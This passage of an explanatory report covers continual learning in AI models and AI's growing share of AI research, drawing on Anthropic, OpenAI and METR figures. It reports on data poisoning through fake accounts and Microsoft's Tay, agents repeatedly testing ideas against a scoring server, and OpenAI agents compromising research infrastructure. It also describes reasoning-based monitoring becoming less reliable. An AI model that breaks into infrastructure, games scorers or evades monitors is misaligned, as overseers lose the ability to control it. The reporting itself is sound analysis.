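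AI may help with this. According to the same article, GPT-6 Astra worked out from a small model's weights that the model played the video game Pong. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that Astra also edited 0.016% of another small model's weights, raising that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. But these models were thousands of times smaller than Astra, and Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, thinks Astra had probably learned from earlier experiments by people. Barez expects a full understanding of the most advanced models to take much longer.

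A developer can restore an older checkpoint without understanding what went wrong, but if update 40 of 100 was harmful, going back to checkpoint 39 also discards the 60 later updates. Subtracting only update 40 is risky too, because training computed the later updates for weights that included it, and nobody would have tested the resulting model.

Liu and colleagues offer a cleaner way to remove updates. Many developers release a compressed model in which each weight in a block takes one of only sixteen values. Suppose two neighbouring values are 0.10 and 0.20. Anything from 0.10 up to 0.15 rounds down to 0.10, so an update can move the weight to 0.14 without changing its rounded value. The method keeps every update within such gaps and stores the new knowledge in a separate file, so it can always recover the original model exactly. However, the gaps fill up, and across two runs with an 8-billion-parameter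 model, the score on each new task fell by nearly half between the first task and the last.

Reversal is therefore a weaker reason than it first appears, provided the developer keeps its old checkpoints and notices the damage in time.

### A separate model for every user

Most of the difficulties described so far apply to a single model that everyone shares. A model that learned from only one person would avoid some of them, since its mistakes would affect only that person, but it would lose the efficiency of serving many users with one model.

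A processor spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. When many people use the same model, it can fetch each weight once and apply it to many requests together, but it can't do this if each person has a separate model. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 GB at two bytes per weight, so a million personal copies would need 54,000 terabytes of storage, and the processor would have to keep swapping copies in and out of memory.

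Adapters solve most of this. For an input x, a layer with weights W normally computes Wx. With an adapter, it computes

Wx + B(Ax)

where A and B are two much smaller matrices that belong to one user. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 16 (a measure of its size) has 131,072, or 0.8% as many. The processor still computes Wx for everyone together and adds a small personal correction. Transformer compares the memory an adapter needs to that of a short phone video. At 100 MB each, a million adapters would take 100 terabytes, which is quite manageable.

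But an adapter has limited capacity, and Transformer points out that it suits small adjustments better than large new skills. It also works only with the model it was trained with, so upgrading the shared model would mean retraining every adapter. The company would also have to repeat the $7,500 check, which was affordable for one shared model, for every user's update, or settle for a far weaker check.

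There is also too little data. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that weight updates need so many examples that successful products have had to teach everyone's model the same thing. He had not seen a product whose weights learned different things for different users. Baseten (2026), which sells AI infrastructure, expects the cost of continual learning to rise with how many different things a model has to remember, so a narrow job is much easier to support than a general assistant.

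Customers also may not want a model whose behavior changes while they use it. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, the company's Gabe Goodhart says that static weights build trust because what worked yesterday should work today. If every employee had a slightly different AI travel agent, the support team might be unable to reproduce a problem that one of them reported.

### Private data and hostile users

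Suppose Maria books several trips to a clinic in Lisbon, and the travel company trains a shared model on her requests. A colleague who asks about Lisbon might then get a suggestion that reveals where Maria has been going. Training a separate adapter for each user would prevent this leak, but Maria might still ask the company to delete what it has learned about her.

Deleting Maria's data from the weights is difficult, and a model that cannot recall the data may still retain traces of it. O'Neill and colleagues looked at 54 cases in which a model trained on repeated statements had forgotten a fact and failed every question about it. In the median case, the model retained 69% of the increase in probability that training had given to a statement of the fact. The surest way to remove Maria's data is to return to a checkpoint from before the training and redo the later updates without it.

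Users can also deliberately teach a model to behave badly. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that was supposed to learn from conversations on Twitter. Within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline and blamed a coordinated attack. Some of the worst messages repeated what users had told Tay to say. Microsoft never published a full technical account, so it is unclear how much of this behavior came from changes to Tay's weights.

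Some manipulation is harder to notice than offensive messages. A hotel could have a few hundred accounts repeatedly accept its overpriced rooms, and an agent that learns from acceptances would recommend them more often, even though each booking would look normal. A developer can filter suspicious accounts and limit how much any one user affects the training, but those safeguards are a form of supervision, so a model learning entirely by itself would not have them.

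### Whose approval covers the new weights?

Before releasing a model, a developer tests it for dangerous abilities, invites outsiders to attack it and publishes the results. Business customers run their own tests. These results apply only to the checkpoint tested, so a model that changes its weights loses its certification. Liu and colleagues call this loss the main drawback of continual learning in deployment, ahead of computing time. Their method can always recover the certified model, but they don't claim that its certification covers the updated one.

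Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's 2025 safety framework required a full assessment after every small model update. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to deploy, but covers small updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2025 called for a full new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Both therefore depended on somebody noticing when small changes had added up to a large one, which is much easier with a few named releases a year than with a model that changes every few hours.

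Frequent changes would also complicate safety research. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that much of this research assumes frozen weights. Researchers might spend months studying a checkpoint that is no longer in use. The Rio Times reports that Fan and colleagues, whose model rewrote its own weights, want a person to approve every model produced this way.

EU law mostly allows systems to keep learning if the changes are planned. Under the AI Act, which the EU is phasing in, a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, needs a new assessment of whether it meets the rules after a substantial modification. But if the system continues to learn, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it in the original assessment. Providers of these systems must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's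 biased outputs become inputs for its later learning. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a developer's later training as part of the same model's life cycle, so an update doesn't automatically create a new model in law.

The US Food and Drug Administration takes a similar approach to medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. For example, a company might plan to retrain its X-ray software on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it still finds a stated share of tumours. The agency's guidance allows automatic updates as well as manual ones.

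Neither system bans a model from learning after release. But a model that chooses what it learns would be hard to fit into either, because its developer can't describe the changes in advance.

### Do the weights need to change at all?

If notes and long contexts work well enough, a company has little reason to take on these problems. Researchers disagree about whether they do.

Patel's argument in the June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay starts with work that nobody can simulate. A developer can give a thousand agents the same programming task and identical copies of the project, but nobody can rerun an election or the founding of a company that way. An agent can get the information it needs for such work only by doing the job, and Patel considers it wasteful that the model learns nothing permanent from it.

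Patel also doubts that the context can hold everything. Llama 3 70B, an older open model, needs 320 KB of memory for each token in its context. Its weights take up 140 GB, so a context longer than about 430,000 tokens needs more memory than the model itself. Training fitted 15 trillion tokens into those weights, or about 0.075 bits per token. Patel thinks this compression is useful because it forces a model to keep general ideas and drop details. Notes are compact too, but Patel compares them to teaching the saxophone by having each beginner write advice for the next, who has never touched one.

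Others see no need for models to change their own weights. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning, according to Transformer. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that AI would transform the world even without continual learning. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Epoch AI's *the huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that context lengths have been growing about 30-fold a year. At Llama's memory use per token, a context of 30 million tokens would take 9.6 terabytes, so that growth can't continue for long unless each token needs much less memory. Patel acknowledges that methods for reducing memory use already exist.

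In the experiments, whether text or weight updates worked better depended on what the model had to learn. For separate facts, Qwen3-4B did far better with a fact in its prompt than after twenty weight updates. We updates may be better for connecting facts. Inc. Russia describes Synapse, a method from Georgia Tech that trained models on invented news from the 2030s. With Synapse, Gemma 3 answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 54% for an alternative method, and the advantage was especially large on questions that linked several events. Database lookup still worked better for exact numbers, such as a hurricane's wind speed.

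There is less evidence on skills, which matter most to Patel's argument. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) found, on a single adversarial task, that updating an agent's weights helped it with later scenarios more than keeping its experience in the context did, and caused less forgetting.

Patel proposes several methods, including on-policy self-distillation. A copy of the model with a week's work in its context acts as the teacher, and the same model without that context is trained to match the teacher's predictions. O'Neill and colleagues tested a small version of this, with one fact in the teacher's context. After training on twenty facts, the model correctly answered 27% to 31% of questions about the earlier ones, compared with 46% after ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples. The method could do better on skills than on isolated facts, but these results give little reason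 to think it will solve forgetting by itself.

### The forecasts for 2026

In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had some evidence that continual learning was "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer reports both remarks.

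With less than a month of the year left, Douglas's forecast looks wrong if it meant a released model whose weights keep learning from each user. Google's "sleep" method and the self-editing 27B model are real advances, but both are laboratory work. The forecast holds up better if learning through notes counts, since notes clearly helped Claude models on CL-Bench. That benefit, however, depends on related tasks and reliable feedback.

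In December 2025, Patel, quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, expected continual learning to improve gradually, as learning from context had since GPT-3, rather than be solved all at once. His view describes 2026 better than either optimistic forecast.

Patel imagines an AI at the end of 2027 that works alongside someone for a week and then gets a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-up, the base model absorbs what the AI learned that week, and so do the versions other people use. A person would still approve each update, but without seeing what was in it.

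## How much of AI research does AI now do, and what is left to people?

A model can also help its developer build a better model without changing its own weights. Suppose a researcher at an AI company has an idea for a cheaper way to train models. An agent writes the code, trains a few small models with and without the change, fixes a bug in one run and reports the results. The researcher's team then decides whether to use the idea in the next full training run. The agent's successor benefits from this work and may do the same kind of work better.

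Much of this work is engineering. Anthropic says in a November 2026 investor video (transcribed by Willison, 2026) that moving its software to a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months, but that its Mythos model got Claude running on AMD chips in three days with almost no human help.

### What Anthropic's figures count

According to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

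The first figure measures who wrote the code, which can be different from who decided what to write. If an engineer asks for a change, rejects two attempts and accepts the third, Claude still counts as the author.

The second figure overstates progress because people do more of the tasks that become quicker. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, distinguished the speed of work from its value in a survey on AI use at work. Someone may finish tasks much faster, but some of those tasks may be extra ones that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher who used to test the two most promising of ten ideas can now test all ten, but the other eight are less promising.

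Thomas Kwa, who works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, points out that faster coding can only help so much because researchers also have other work to do. If a researcher who spends half the day coding and half designing and interpreting experiments no longer had to spend any time coding, they could produce twice as many results. They would also produce twice as much code, assuming each result still needed the same amount of code and other work. Yet Tom's Hardware reports that by June Anthropic's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Either much of the extra code is less valuable, or code is replacing some of the other work.

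In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Leading work means more than writing the code for it. Anthropic's June essay describes how employees progress from carrying out tasks specified by others, to designing their own approach to a given goal, to deciding which problems are worth solving. Leading under supervision probably corresponds best to the middle stage.

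Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the 26%, and a small bias in those ratings could change the figure a lot. If Claude led 15% of the work, a rater that recognised all of it but also wrongly credited Claude with 13% of the rest would report 26%. The rise since February is harder to explain this way, because a rater with the same bias would have reported at least 13% then too.

### What METR found

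On 5 November, METR published an outside estimate, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It draws on data from about 11 weeks of access, from mid-August to late October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and spending on agents. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the report at length.

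METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The clearest public evidence is a combined benchmark score, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Well-specified tasks are relatively easy to score because their goals are clear. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that current training methods generally improve measurable abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify. Progress may therefore have sped up less on tasks such as choosing a good research question.

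METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. But nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI, so METR's attribution to AI is less certain than the speed-up itself. Progress has sped up for other reasons before. Epoch AI found that the best models' scores began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's comparison period includes that faster growth, so the new doubling comes on top of it.

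Staff reports also point to AI, but they are hard to interpret. In informal Slack polls and interviews, employees using Anthropic's strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This could be consistent with a doubling overall. If 55% of the work became 12 times as fast and the rest stayed the same, the total time would fall to

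0.45 + 0.55 / 12 ≈ 0.50

of what it was. People may also misjudge their own gains. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

METR heard that most of the help came from AI assisting people, with signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. It saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail.

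Outsiders can't check that last judgement, because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. Anthropic had the right to redact anything in the roughly 100-page report, and it cut most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still say what kind of access it had and which findings depended on the missing material. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they give it access to their models.

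### Meeting a threshold in advance

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold that applies if the company observes or expects dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In a review published alongside its assessment, METR (2026) concluded that this understated the acceleration. In its 2 November filing, Anthropic said it could reach the threshold imminently. Eight days later, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

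Anthropic has a good reason to act on expectations. Infobae reports that Anthropic's data on the pace of progress arrive late, so the company might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened. At double speed, for example, 11 weeks, the length of METR's access, would bring as much progress as about five months at the old pace.

The announcement therefore doesn't confirm that current models have already doubled the speed of research, though Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks the threshold has already been crossed.

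The two sides may disagree partly because they use different baselines. METR compares Anthropic's present pace with its past pace, while the August report compared it with the pace Anthropic would manage today without AI. Suppose Anthropic's pace has doubled from 1 to 2, but would have reached 1.4 without AI because the company has more staff and computers. AI then accounts for 0.6 of the 1.0 increase, which is a majority, but it makes research only 2 / 1.4 ≈ 1.4 times as fast as it would be without AI.

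### Nine agents on one research problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the agents' work is easier to separate from the people's. The problem was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise models more capable than themselves.

The experiment went as follows:

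1. The researchers chose the problem, the models and the score. The strong model, or student, was Qwen 3-4B-Base, and the weak teacher was a model about an eighth of its size.
2. Two researchers spent seven days trying to improve four promising methods from earlier work. Their result became the baseline.
3. The researchers set up nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction. The copies also had a shared forum and access to a server that scored their results.
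4. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and revised their methods for five days.

The score was the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's full potential − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60% and the student could reach 80% with ideal training, a student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5. The human researchers achieved a PGR of 0.23, which would be 64.6% in this example. The agents reached 0.97, which would be 79.4%.

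Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000 for 800 hours of agent work, or roughly $22 an hour. The two people would have worked about 112 hours if they kept to eight hours a day, so the agents had roughly seven times as long. A large part of the agents' advantage is that this extra time is cheap enough to buy in such quantity.

However, The Decoder reports that the improvement disappeared when Anthropic tried it in production. The agents may have found something that worked only for these two small models and this dataset. They could also repeatedly check their ideas against the scoring server, which carries the same risk as trying many prompts on one set of selection cases.

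In a later study of a more practical problem, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced all ten while largely preserving the models' general abilities. But Anthropic notes that its tests are only proxies for real misbehaviour, and that nobody checked whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a released model would normally undergo.

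In both studies, people chose a problem with a score that software could compute, which let the agents learn from hundreds of attempts. Many research questions have no such score, or take one very expensive training run to answer.

### OpenAI's target and its critics

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, also under human supervision. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

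The agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also warns that counts of code and experiments are hard to interpret, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will increasingly delay the rest. If people still did 10% of the work at their old speed, research would be at most ten times as fast, even if agents did the other 90% instantly.

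Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but also that greatly accelerating the field may not be the right collective choice. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic would slow down or pause only if rival labs near the frontier verifiably did the same.

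Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison, considers Anthropic's position inconsistent. He argues that a company that wants to slow recursive self-improvement should bar itself from using its best model for frontier research while letting everyone else use it, so that the model doesn't help the leader pull further ahead. Howard himself would prefer to spread the technology as widely as possible, not to slow it down. The obvious objection to his argument is that the company would soon lose its lead to rivals that didn't restrict themselves.

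Other critics suspect marketing. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school, who saw some marketing and very sincere beliefs in Anthropic's account of its own productivity. Anthropic certainly has an incentive to market itself, and in its investor video it predicts that Claude will discover ways to train models with less compute "entirely by itself". METR's assessment is more convincing than such predictions because METR had nothing to sell, but the assessment covers only one company.

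Many safety researchers worry that the companies are right about the pace. Fortune (2026) reports their fear that AI abilities will improve much faster than methods for controlling them. thezvi argues that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and quotes an estimate by Benjamin Todd that AI research could be close to fully automated by the end of 2027. Both extrapolations assume that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to automate as the earlier ones. OpenAI's records of its agents' activity give some reason to doubt this.

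### The work that people still do

People still choose most of the goals. High-level planning accounts for a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produce for its researchers. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic's customers typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026).

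Claude is getting better at the smaller decisions within a project. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But choosing the next experiment is much easier than deciding what to study for the next year, partly because the goal is already fixed.

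People also decide what counts as a good result, even though models now do much of the grading. Wen and colleagues chose the PGR score, and engineers still review code. The Next Web describes that review as a new constraint because Claude writes code faster than people can read it. Supervising the agents may become harder. OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' written reasoning to find misbehaviour, and Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down.

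People also still control computing power. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed computing power to other models. The company could evidently restrict one model quickly, but this barely reduced the total amount of training.

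People also decide whether to stop work on a model or release it. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down part of its training system and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. People could stop the work only once somebody noticed the problem, and by then the agents had already broken in.

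Anthropic told investors that it does not expect it to be safe to let Claude build successive frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, even if that becomes technically possible. Infobae reports that the company is considering changes to its safety policy to keep people in charge of the process.
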